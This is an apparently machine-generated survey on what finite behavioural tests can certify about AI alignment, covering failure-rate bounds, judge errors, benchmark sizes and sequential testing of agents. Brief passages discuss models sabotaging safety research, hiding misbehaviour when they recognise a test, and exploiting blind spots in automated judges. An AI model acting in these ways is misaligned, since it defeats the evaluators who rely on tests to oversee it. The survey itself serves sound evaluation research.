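# What a Finite Number of Behavioural Tests Can Certify About the Alignment of Neural Networks

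## What it means to certify a model by testing it

Behavioural certification uses a finite number of tests to support a claim about how an AI system will behave on untested inputs. Most of these systems are large language models, which are neural networks that take in a text, called the prompt, and produce another text in reply. Developers, outside auditors and government institutes test these models, and many of the tests concern alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The theory behind certification comes largely from statistics and theoretical computer science.

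Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 prompts that ask for help with something harmful. The model refuses every time, and the developer wants to announce that it is safe. That claim also covers prompts the auditor never sent, other answers the model might have given to the same prompts, and perhaps the reason the model refused. Mathematics can justify part of that claim. If the auditor drew the prompts at random, 1,000 refusals support a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but no feasible number of refusals can show that the model never fails.

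### The parts of the inference

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) describes an evaluation as a series of steps. The tester draws an item, such as a prompt, from a probability distribution. The model produces an output, possibly at random, and a judge turns the item and the output into a response such as pass or fail. The tester then uses a finite list of these responses to infer a property of the model and reach a verdict. Each step involves choices that change what the verdict means.

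A language model is a function with random outputs. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), a sampling step picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. For a fixed prompt, the elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. It depends on the network and on settings such as temperature, which controls how freely the sampler departs from the most likely token. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt and got no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

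A certificate has to cover a whole configuration. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify automated judges that monitor the outputs of a "fixed" generator. By "fixed" they mean that the generator keeps the same weights (the numbers inside the network that training sets), decoding procedure, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and distribution of prompts between certification and deployment. A change in deployment that alters the certified distribution requires a new certificate.

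The test distribution gives the probability of each input in testing, and the use distribution gives its probability in actual use. The two often differ by design. The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) consists of several thousand requests, in six languages, that all violate the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a run of 3,112 prompts designed to elicit violations, and cautions that they do not reflect a general sample of user queries. The prompts produced so few violating images in one mode that OpenAI repeated them, reaching 6,944 attempts. The repeats add evidence only about the randomness of the system's output on those 3,112 prompts.

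A failure rate on prompts like these probably overstates the rate in ordinary use, but tests can also understate it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Snow may then act as a trigger, a feature of the input that switches the model to a different behaviour. The trigger's share of inputs is *a* in testing and *b* in use, and the problem arises when *b* is much larger than *a*.

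The judge is the person, program or model that labels an answer as a failure or not. Nazeri and colleagues allow a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Judges make mistakes, and sometimes the whole result depends on whether those mistakes are caught. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested for the UK government's AI Security Institute whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage AI safety research when placed as research assistants in simulated scenarios. A language model acting as judge flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. Human reviewers read a subset of the flagged transcripts and concluded that the judge was wrong about every one, so the finding of no sabotage depends on their overruling it. The team also had to decide how to count results, because the automated tester could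 rewind a conversation and try again, leaving several branches in one scenario. They defined separate measures for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches.

Given a distribution and a judge, the failure rate p is the probability that the judge labels the model's answer a failure on an input drawn from that distribution. It is the average of the prompts' elicitation probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. A model that fails one time in a thousand on every prompt therefore has p = 0.001, as does a model that always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. The judge's errors also affect p. If the judge misses one harmful answer in five and raises no false alarms, a p of 0.3 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 0.375 per cent.

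### Certificates and their two errors

A certificate is a claim about a model, issued by a procedure that has at most a fixed probability, the error chance α, of issuing it if the claim is false. The simplest claim is that the model's failure rate p is no higher than a tolerated rate p0. The number of tests is n. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in much this sense, for high-confidence bounds over a distribution of prompts. The developer's "safe" then becomes the statement that, for this model at this temperature and with this system prompt, the named judge would label at most 0.3 per cent of answers to prompts from the named distribution as failures, with an error chance of 5 per cent for the procedure behind the statement.

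*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) calls a certification procedure sound if it never certifies a misaligned model (no false positives) and complete if it never refuses an aligned one (no false negatives). It then loosens soundness to require only that the chance of certifying a misaligned model stay below a stated number. According to Agarwal, all current alignment evaluations work under this looser definition.

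A procedure can easily provide one protection without the other. It is perfectly sound if it never issues a certificate, and perfectly complete if it certifies every model. Suppose the auditor sets p0 at 0.003 and certifies a model only if it passes all 1,000 tests. A model that fails on average once in a thousand answers is well within the limit, but it has only about a 37 per cent chance of passing them all. The auditor would refuse to certify it about 63 per cent of the time, so a missing certificate is weak evidence that a model is bad.

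α describes the testing procedure, not the chance that a certified model is bad. An auditor who tests 1,000 models at α = 0.05, all of which miss the claim, may certify 50 of them on average, and all of those certificates would be false. How much a certificate should reassure anyone about a particular model also depends on how common bad models are among those tested, which α does not measure.

Guarantees of this shape go by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The term comes from the theory of machine learning, where, as the survey chapter *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts, Leslie Valiant introduced the model in 1984. In the informal description in *PAC-learning is Undecidable* (2018), a learner need not recover the true rule exactly. It only has to output an approximate one most of the time. A tester who estimates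 a failure rate is in the same position. Write p̂ for the estimate and ε for the accuracy, the distance by which the estimate may be off. The guarantee is then

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α.

"Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to 1 − α. The tester needs ε because a finite sample leaves some inputs untried, and α because a random sample is occasionally unrepresentative. Wu and colleagues, who write δ for α as much of the literature does, require the inequality to hold for every model in the class under test, so the tester cannot assume that the model being tested is well behaved. A certificate for p ≤ p0 is also a PAC guarantee, with p0 as the allowance for imperfection.

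| Symbol | Meaning | In the case of the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| p | failure rate | unknown |
| p0 | tolerated rate | 0.003, say |
| α | error chance | 0.05, say |
| n | number of tests | 1,000 |
| ε | accuracy of an estimate; or distance, the share of answers that must change for the model to have a property exactly | 0.01, if the auditor wants p to within one percentage point |
| a, b | a trigger's share of inputs in testing and in use | unknown |

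### What the tester may choose and see

Srivastava sorts testers by their access to the model. A tester with passive access draws random inputs from the test distribution and reads the outputs. With adaptive access, the tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers and may go outside the test distribution. With internal access, which Srivastava calls "white-box", the tester can read the model's weights, its activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input) or the probabilities it assigns to tokens. The hierarchy resembles an earlier one in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a paper on auditing predictors, which separates auditors who see samples, those who can query the predictor on any input and those who can read its code.

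In many fields, testers cannot choose inputs freely. Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011), in *Active Property Testing*, point out that a researcher with a database of patients can order a test for any of them, but cannot ask whether a patient would still have the disease if some of his features were different. They therefore study an intermediate setting in which the tester draws a large pool of unlabelled examples and requests labels for only a few. By contrast, anyone with access to a language model can type in an invented prompt, though judging the responses often takes most of the effort.

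More freedom helps a tester find failures, but it also changes what the failure count means. Three failures among 1,000 random prompts give an estimate of p. If the tester found those three by following up promising answers, the ratio no longer estimates p. Real evaluations tend to combine several types of access. In the study by Souly and colleagues, a language model steered each conversation in response to the target's replies, which is adaptive access. The team could also read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5, so the finding of no sabotage is based on different evidence for different models.

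### Four kinds of claim

The developer could be making any of four claims by calling the model "safe". The easiest to test is that the model's failure rate, p, is at most some limit, p0. An example is that the model helps with fraud in at most 3 of every 1,000 conversations in which a user asks for such help. Testing this claim requires a random sample of conversations and a judge, but no theory of how the model works.

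Sometimes each answer is acceptable and the fault lies in how the answers fit together. Chaudhary and colleagues certify whether a model's responses differ across demographic groups, which no judge can tell from a single response. An alignment example is consistency under a change of audience: the model gives the same account of a product's risks to a regulator as to the company selling it. Claims of this sort say that the model's answers have a pattern, and the branch of computer science that deals with them is property testing. Balcan and colleagues define a property P as a set of functions, and the distance from a function f to that set, when inputs x follow a distribution D, as

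dist(f, P) = min over g in P of Pr( f(x) ≠ g(x) ).

The distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for f to have the property. A property tester uses few queries to accept functions that have the property and reject those at distance ε or more, in each case with probability at least 2/3 in their definition. Its answer is not guaranteed for functions that lack the property but are at a distance less than ε.

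Another claim is that the model never fails, for example that no prompt will get it to write working instructions for a nerve agent. Wu and colleagues distinguish the worst-case risk, which is the highest over all tasks, from the profile of average risks on each task. A model can have a tiny p even if one prompt makes it fail every time. Outputs are also random, and Nazeri and colleagues observe that the probability of a harmful output is rarely exactly zero, so a usable version of the claim is that no prompt has an elicitation probability above a stated threshold.

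The last kind concerns the disposition that produces the answers. A model that has never sabotaged safety research in a test may have no tendency to do so, or it may hold back whenever it could be caught. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss the second sort of model, which is partly why they measured test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes alignment testing from ordinary software testing by its target. A software tester compares behaviour with a fixed specification of inputs and outputs, whereas an alignment tester tries to infer a hidden normative structure that the behaviour only partly reveals. A judge can label an answer as harmful, but it is much less clear what it would mean to label an answer as coming from the wrong motive.

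### Testing compared with proof

Agarwal contrasts testing a model with proving a sorting program correct. People accept the sorting program because someone can prove that its output is in order for every admissible input. The proof does not depend on how many lists the program has already sorted correctly, and it involves no sample, distribution or error probability.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra considered a hardware circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2 to the power 54 possible multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra wrote that as long as the multiplier is a black box, the only option is "testing by sampling", which may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the mechanism's internal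 structure, and in this context he remarked that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His standard was correctness on every input. A claim about a failure rate is weaker, so sampling can support it without any knowledge of the structure.

Internal access allows some mixing of the two. Nazeri and colleagues calculate the exact probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They search for harmful answers to a fixed prompt and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt, however poor the search, but a developer who wants to certify that the model is safe needs an upper bound.

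A proof also needs a formal statement of what counts as correct. This takes one line for sorting, but nobody has a comparable statement for "harmful" or "honest". A proof about a language model would therefore have to adopt some judge's labels as its definition, including the judge's mistakes.

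## Bounding a failure rate from a random sample

A thousand refusals support a failure rate below about 0.3 per cent because a model with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once. Suppose that every test draws a fresh prompt from the test distribution and a fresh answer from the model, so that the tests are independent. A model with failure rate p passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes all n with probability

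(1 − p)^n.

The auditor wants to certify that p is at most p0, and will do so only after a clean sheet, meaning a result with no observed failure. If p is really above p0, the chance of a clean sheet is below (1 − p0)^n. The error chance therefore stays within α as long as (1 − p0)^n ≤ α, which means

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p0)) ≈ ln(1/α) / p0.

The simpler expression on the right gives slightly more tests than are needed, so it is safe to use. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996, which gives the "rule of three": after n tests without a failure, p is at most about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

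| Tolerated rate p0 | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| one in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 1.5 times as many tests, but lowering the tolerated failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

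The bound does not depend on the model's size or architecture, or on the number of possible prompts. The test treats the model as a coin with an unknown bias, so 299 clean tests certify a failure rate of at most 1 per cent for both a 300-neuron network and the largest language model. However, the tests bound only the average failure rate over the named distribution.

### When some tests fail

Requiring zero failures often rejects models whose failure rate is below the limit. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing 299 tests in a row, a model needs a failure rate of about 0.035 per cent, nearly thirty times lower than the limit. An auditor can reject fewer good models by allowing a few failures and running more tests.

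The Clopper-Pearson interval handles this case exactly. If the auditor sees k failures in n tests, the upper bound on p is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is α. The true rate exceeds this bound only when the auditor has seen an unusually low count, which happens with probability at most α. Three failures in 1,000 tests give an upper bound of 0.77 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With no failures, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), which the rule of three approximates.

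The table below shows how the number of tests required grows with the number of failures allowed, when p0 is 1 per cent and α is 0.05. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 0.2 per cent is certified.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance that the 0.2% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The auditor has to choose a row before testing. Someone who plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 473 gets two chances to certify, which raises the chance of error above 5 per cent. There are valid rules for stopping early or continuing, but they need different mathematics.

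Some judges return a score instead of a pass or a fail, for example a harmfulness rating between 0 and 1. For the average of such scores, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr( |observed average − true average| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The proof uses the exponential of each score's deviation from its mean, e^(s·deviation), for some positive number s. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected value of this exponential is at most e^(s²/8). Because the scores are independent, one can multiply the n expected values together, and choosing s to minimise the result gives the bound. To know the average to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs 18,445 tests, and to within a tenth of a point, about 1.8 million.

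Hoeffding's bound is loose for rare failures because it allows for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have. Applied to 1,000 tests without a failure, it shows only that p is below about 3.9 per cent, whereas the rule of three gives 0.3 per cent. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that the bound also holds only for a sample size fixed in advance.

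### Ultra-low failure rates

Engineers faced the three-billion-test problem long before language models existed. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This limit excluded software faults, but the equipment increasingly relied on software, and two 1993 papers argued that testing could not show software to be that reliable.

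Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or over a million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

They also examined the popular shortcut of extrapolating from how the failure rate fell as programmers removed bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

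Fast testing helps only when a system gets few inputs in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test ten times a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. In contrast, a language model that answers a billion prompts a day would still fail about once a day if its failure rate were one in a billion. To certify that rate, an auditor would need three days' worth of its traffic without a failure, and a judge that could label every answer correctly.

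Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate who watches a program run for t0 hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t0/(t0 + t). The observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. The aviation requirement of no more than one failure per billion hours was not excessive, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

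According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also notes that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found the basic message still valid. They denied having set a fixed numerical ceiling, since the limit depends on how much testing someone can do. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but there was still doubt about whether the "test oracle", the equivalent of the judge, was completely trustworthy.

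### Evidence from before the test

An auditor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much such knowledge helps in assessing self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Classical statistics, the approach used so far in this section, requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that a self-driving car's fatality rate is no higher.

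Zhao and colleagues asked the assessor for only one prior judgement: the probability θ that the car already meets an engineering goal g, which they set a hundred times below the human rate. Many prior distributions fit that judgement, and their method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. It puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above p0, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that p is at most p0 is then at least

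θ(1 − g)^n / [ θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n ].

The requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million when θ is 90 per cent, and rises to 476 million when θ is 10 per cent. For a language model with a tolerated failure rate of 0.1 per cent and a goal of 0.001 per cent, the same formula requires about 750 clean tests for the confident assessor (θ at 90 per cent) and 5,200 for the doubtful one (θ at 10 per cent), compared with 2,995 under the classical rule.

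Prior evidence can make most of the tests unnecessary, but it cannot replace them at extremely low failure rates, and it saves tests only if no failures occur. In an example with 43 fatalities, the confident assessor would need 79 billion miles to support a claim that takes 5 billion with the classical method. The assessor's conclusion is also a probability that the system is good, given the assessor's beliefs, whereas α limits how often the procedure certifies bad systems, regardless of anyone's beliefs.

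The prior beliefs also need evidence to support them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a car could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of the usual sources of confidence, such as a developer's good record. If we start with no opinion about a method and all ten of its products succeed, the probability that the next will succeed is 11/12, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

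Developers update language models often and may want to reuse evidence from the previous version. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much such evidence would help for a hypothetical car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a failure, enough to certify it. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million failure-free miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor no longer has the strong prior belief that the car meets the engineering goal.

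### An audit of eight safety benchmarks

Kaur applied the zero-failure bound to eight public evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate shows no failures, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability.

| Failure rate | n = 250 | n = 520 | n = 2,100 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
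| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 items needed to bound the failure rate at 1 per cent, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1 per cent. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent. If harmful answers to some type of request occur once in 10,000 attempts, the model is almost certain to show no failures on AdvBench, whether or not anyone has fixed the problem.

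Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new model has halved a failure rate of 1 per cent, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. A tester using AdvBench would have a 23 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

This audit considers only the suites' sizes. Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them, and not all the suites test for harmful answers. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam.

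Kaur also asked when passing every test gives an auditor stronger evidence than failing exactly one. Suppose the failure rate is either p or half of p. Passing all n tests multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about e^(np/2). A single failure doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, because a model with that rate is twice as likely to fail any given test, but the n − 1 passes divide those odds by almost the same e^(np/2). The two results are equally strong evidence when p is ln 2 / n, or 0.13 per cent for 520 prompts, and passing every test is stronger evidence when p is higher.

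Below that rate, a single failure is stronger evidence than a sample with no failures. At 0.01 per cent, one failure nearly doubles the odds, while a sample with none shifts them by less than 3 per cent. Above that rate, the sample with no failures is stronger evidence. In Kaur's example of a 1 per cent rate, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But once p is above 0.27 per cent, one failure in 520 answers also favours the lower rate, because it is fewer than the higher rate would lead us to expect. At 1 per cent, for example, a model would fail about five times.

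Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common failures but that developers should stop enlarging them for very rare ones. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate if p is below about 0.0014 per cent. Kaur extends the analysis to testers who adapt their prompts, counting a whole campaign as one test.

### Near-duplicate prompts

All these numbers are for independent tests, but benchmark prompts are often reworded versions of a few templates. A model tends to pass or fail variants of the same template together, so each extra variant adds less information than an independent test would.

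Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A thousand prompts then provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound after no failures rises from 0.3 to about 1 per cent. If all the variants of a template always gave the same result, the thousand prompts would amount to 40 tests and the bound would be about 7 per cent. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only a rough guide, and recommends modelling the correlation itself.

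Similar prompts are harmless in an independent random sample, because their expected frequency matches the distribution. They become a problem when a tester picks a few templates and generates many prompts from each.

Repeated sampling of one prompt raises the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and on one of those four prompts the model misbehaved in only about half of its answers. The card does not give the total number of bad answers among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is the rate users experience.

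In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) cite earlier results showing that slight correlation between successive outcomes can significantly change a conservative reliability estimate.

### Judge errors

A judge that catches 80 per cent of failures and raises no false alarms understates the true rate by a fifth, so 299 clean tests show only that the true rate is at most 1.25 per cent. To certify 1 per cent, the auditor has to show that the reported rate is at most 0.8 per cent, which takes 373 clean tests.

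The correction adds just 74 tests, but it works only if the auditor knows that the judge catches 80 per cent of failures and that figure applies to the failures this model makes. A judge might reach 80 per cent by catching every violent answer and no dangerous financial advice. Running more tests with that judge would not detect the financial advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern, in which language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

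False alarms cause a different problem. If the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable answers, even a model that never fails has only about one chance in 400 of a clean sheet on 299 tests. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, deal with this by moving the threshold. Write s for the share of failures that the judge catches and f for the share of acceptable answers that it flags. The true rate is below p0 exactly when the reported rate is below

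f + (s − f)·p0.

With s at 80 per cent, f at 2 per cent and p0 at 1 per cent, the threshold is 2.78 per cent. The auditor has to distinguish this from the 2 per cent expected for a model that never fails, and needs about 2,500 tests to have an 80 per cent chance of certifying such a model.

This also assumes that s and f are known exactly. Feng and colleagues estimate both from a small set of human-labelled answers and tighten the threshold to allow for the uncertainty. If people had checked 1,000 acceptable answers, the estimate of f could easily be off by 0.7 percentage points, which is almost the whole gap between a perfect model and one at the limit. Labelling more answers with the judge would not reduce this error. The method is better suited to higher tolerated failure rates, and Feng and colleagues' main illustration uses 25 per cent.

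The measured error rates of automated judges vary widely. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio models, compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, so it would report a failure rate of about 14 per cent for a model that never failed on similar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers to adversarial prompts that an automated judge had marked as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437. Since nobody labelled the answers that the judge had passed, the study gives little evidence of how many failures it missed.

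People can remove false alarms by reviewing every flagged answer. Reviewers for the UK's AI Security Institute did this for a subset of their flagged answers. Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the thousands of answers the judge passed.

*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* shows that learned evaluators can also introduce dependencies that break the assumptions behind a certificate, so that a system appears certified while violating its constraints. For instance, a model trained to score well with a particular evaluator might fail mainly in ways that evaluator does not detect.

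### Reused tests and claims chosen late

The zero-failure bound requires the model to be fixed before anyone draws the test prompts. If the prompts are in the training data, the model may have learned to refuse only those prompts. It would then pass every test, whatever its failure rate on new prompts from the same distribution.

Developers can weaken a test without training on it. Suppose a team has 100 candidate models, each with a failure rate of 1 per cent, runs them all on the same 299 prompts and releases one that has no failures. Each candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 299, so if they fail on different prompts, at least one will almost certainly pass. Dividing α by the number of candidates corrects for this and raises the requirement to 757 prompts without a failure. The correction covers only candidates that existed before the test. Once the team uses the results to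 train the next model, it needs new prompts. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets and control access to them.

Choosing the claim after seeing the results has a similar effect. If a model has a failure rate of 1 per cent in each of 20 categories of harm, and the developer runs 299 separate tests on each, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one category will show no failures. Announcing a certificate for that category alone would be misleading. To make a claim about whichever categories show no failures, the developer needs 597 tests in each. Changing the definition of a failure after reading the answers causes a similar problem, which is harder to correct because nobody can count the definitions the developer might have used.

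An auditor can, however, wait for the results before stating the upper bound. The Clopper-Pearson procedure is valid for any number of failures, as long as the auditor fixes the sample, the judge and the category beforehand and reports the bound whatever it turns out to be. Kaur therefore recommends publicly registering these choices before testing. In nine published documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests.

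### Letting regulators set the tolerated rate

A statistical test can show whether p is below p0, but it can't determine what p0 should be. Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that AI regulation leaves this question open. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust without giving a number for acceptable risk. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical test would then check the system without access to its internals, and the developer would have to repeat the test after any material update.

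The mix of test inputs matters as much as the number. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and is sold as 90 per cent accurate. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86 per cent. With the mix of cats and dogs found in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. If an authority required 90 per cent accuracy without specifying the mix, the classifier would pass with the first tester and fail with the second.

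Kaur relates the number of tests to the harm at stake. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds between a failure rate of p and one of half p, a run of tests with no failures has to shift those odds by a factor of 100 towards the lower rate. That takes 915 tests when p is 1 per cent and about 92,000 when it is 0.01 per cent.

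Levy and Perl are more ambitious, but their statistical tool is the weaker part of the proposal. They illustrate the proposal with an emergency braking system and use aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The tool, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal curve to these values and estimates the probability of failure from the curve's tail. An extension averages the results over many inputs and adds a Hoeffding bound. But estimating a failure rate to within one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence takes about 2 × 10^18 samples with Hoeffding's inequality, whereas 4.6 billion samples without a failure are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion.

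The normal curve is also an assumption about the model, and the zero-failure bound does not need it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption often fails when the changes are typing errors in the input to a language model, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one check of this kind, RoMA's estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small enough for testing against a limit of a few per cent, but it is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

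The division of labour that Levy and Perl propose does not depend on RoMA. An authority could set p0 at 0.1 per cent for a named distribution of prompts, keep the prompts secret and require that an independent judge with known error rates find no failures in 2,995 tests. Publishing the limit in advance would stop developers from choosing it after seeing their results. Anyone with access to the model and fresh prompts from the same distribution could repeat the test.

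## Sequential tests and behaviour over many steps

A bound on the failure rate of single answers is of limited use for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a payment service. If an agent makes an unauthorised purchase at 0.3 per cent of its steps, independently of the other steps, it will make at least one in about 14 per cent of 50-step tasks. In practice, steps are not independent, because a mistake at step 10 changes what the agent sees at step 11.

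Statistical model checking avoids this problem by treating a whole run as one test. The auditor chooses a property that a judge can decide from the record of a finished run, such as "no unauthorised purchase within 50 steps", then simulates many runs and uses the number of violations to decide whether the probability of a violation is below a threshold. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. The failure rate p is now the probability that a run violates the property, and 299 clean runs certify that it is at most 1 per cent, as 299 clean answers do for single answers.

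Ordinary model checking uses a complete description of a system's states to calculate the probability that the system satisfies a property, which takes too much time and memory for large systems. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that the statistical version needs only a system that someone can run. It can also handle properties about the order of events, such as "the agent makes no payment until a person has approved it", where neither the payment nor the approval is a failure by itself.

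Some run-level properties require many more samples to test. For example, "the agent rarely enters a state from which it is likely to delete data" involves the probability of entering a state and, within that, the probability of deleting data from it. The auditor therefore needs more runs from the states that each run reaches. In practice, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of tests nested in this way.

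### Wald's sequential test

A fixed plan of 299 runs is wasteful if the agent fails twice in the first ten, and too strict if a good agent fails once. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the auditor certify the agent, reject it or continue testing after each run.

The auditor first chooses a tolerated failure rate, p0, and a lower rate, p1, at which the auditor would want the model to pass. In this example, p0 is 0.01 and p1 is 0.001. Besides α, the test has a second error limit, β, which is the maximum chance of rejecting a model with a failure rate of p1 or less. Both α and β are 5 per cent here.

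The rates between p1 and p0 form the indifference region, where the auditor would accept either verdict. The test needs this gap because a model that fails in 0.999 per cent of runs is almost impossible to tell from one that fails in 1.001 per cent. A narrower gap requires more runs.

After n runs with k failures, the auditor calculates how much more probable these results are for a model at p1 than for a model at p0:

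R = [ p1^k · (1 − p1)^(n−k) ] / [ p0^k · (1 − p0)^(n−k) ].

R starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The auditor certifies the model once R reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 19, and rejects it once R falls to β/(1 − α), which is 1/19.

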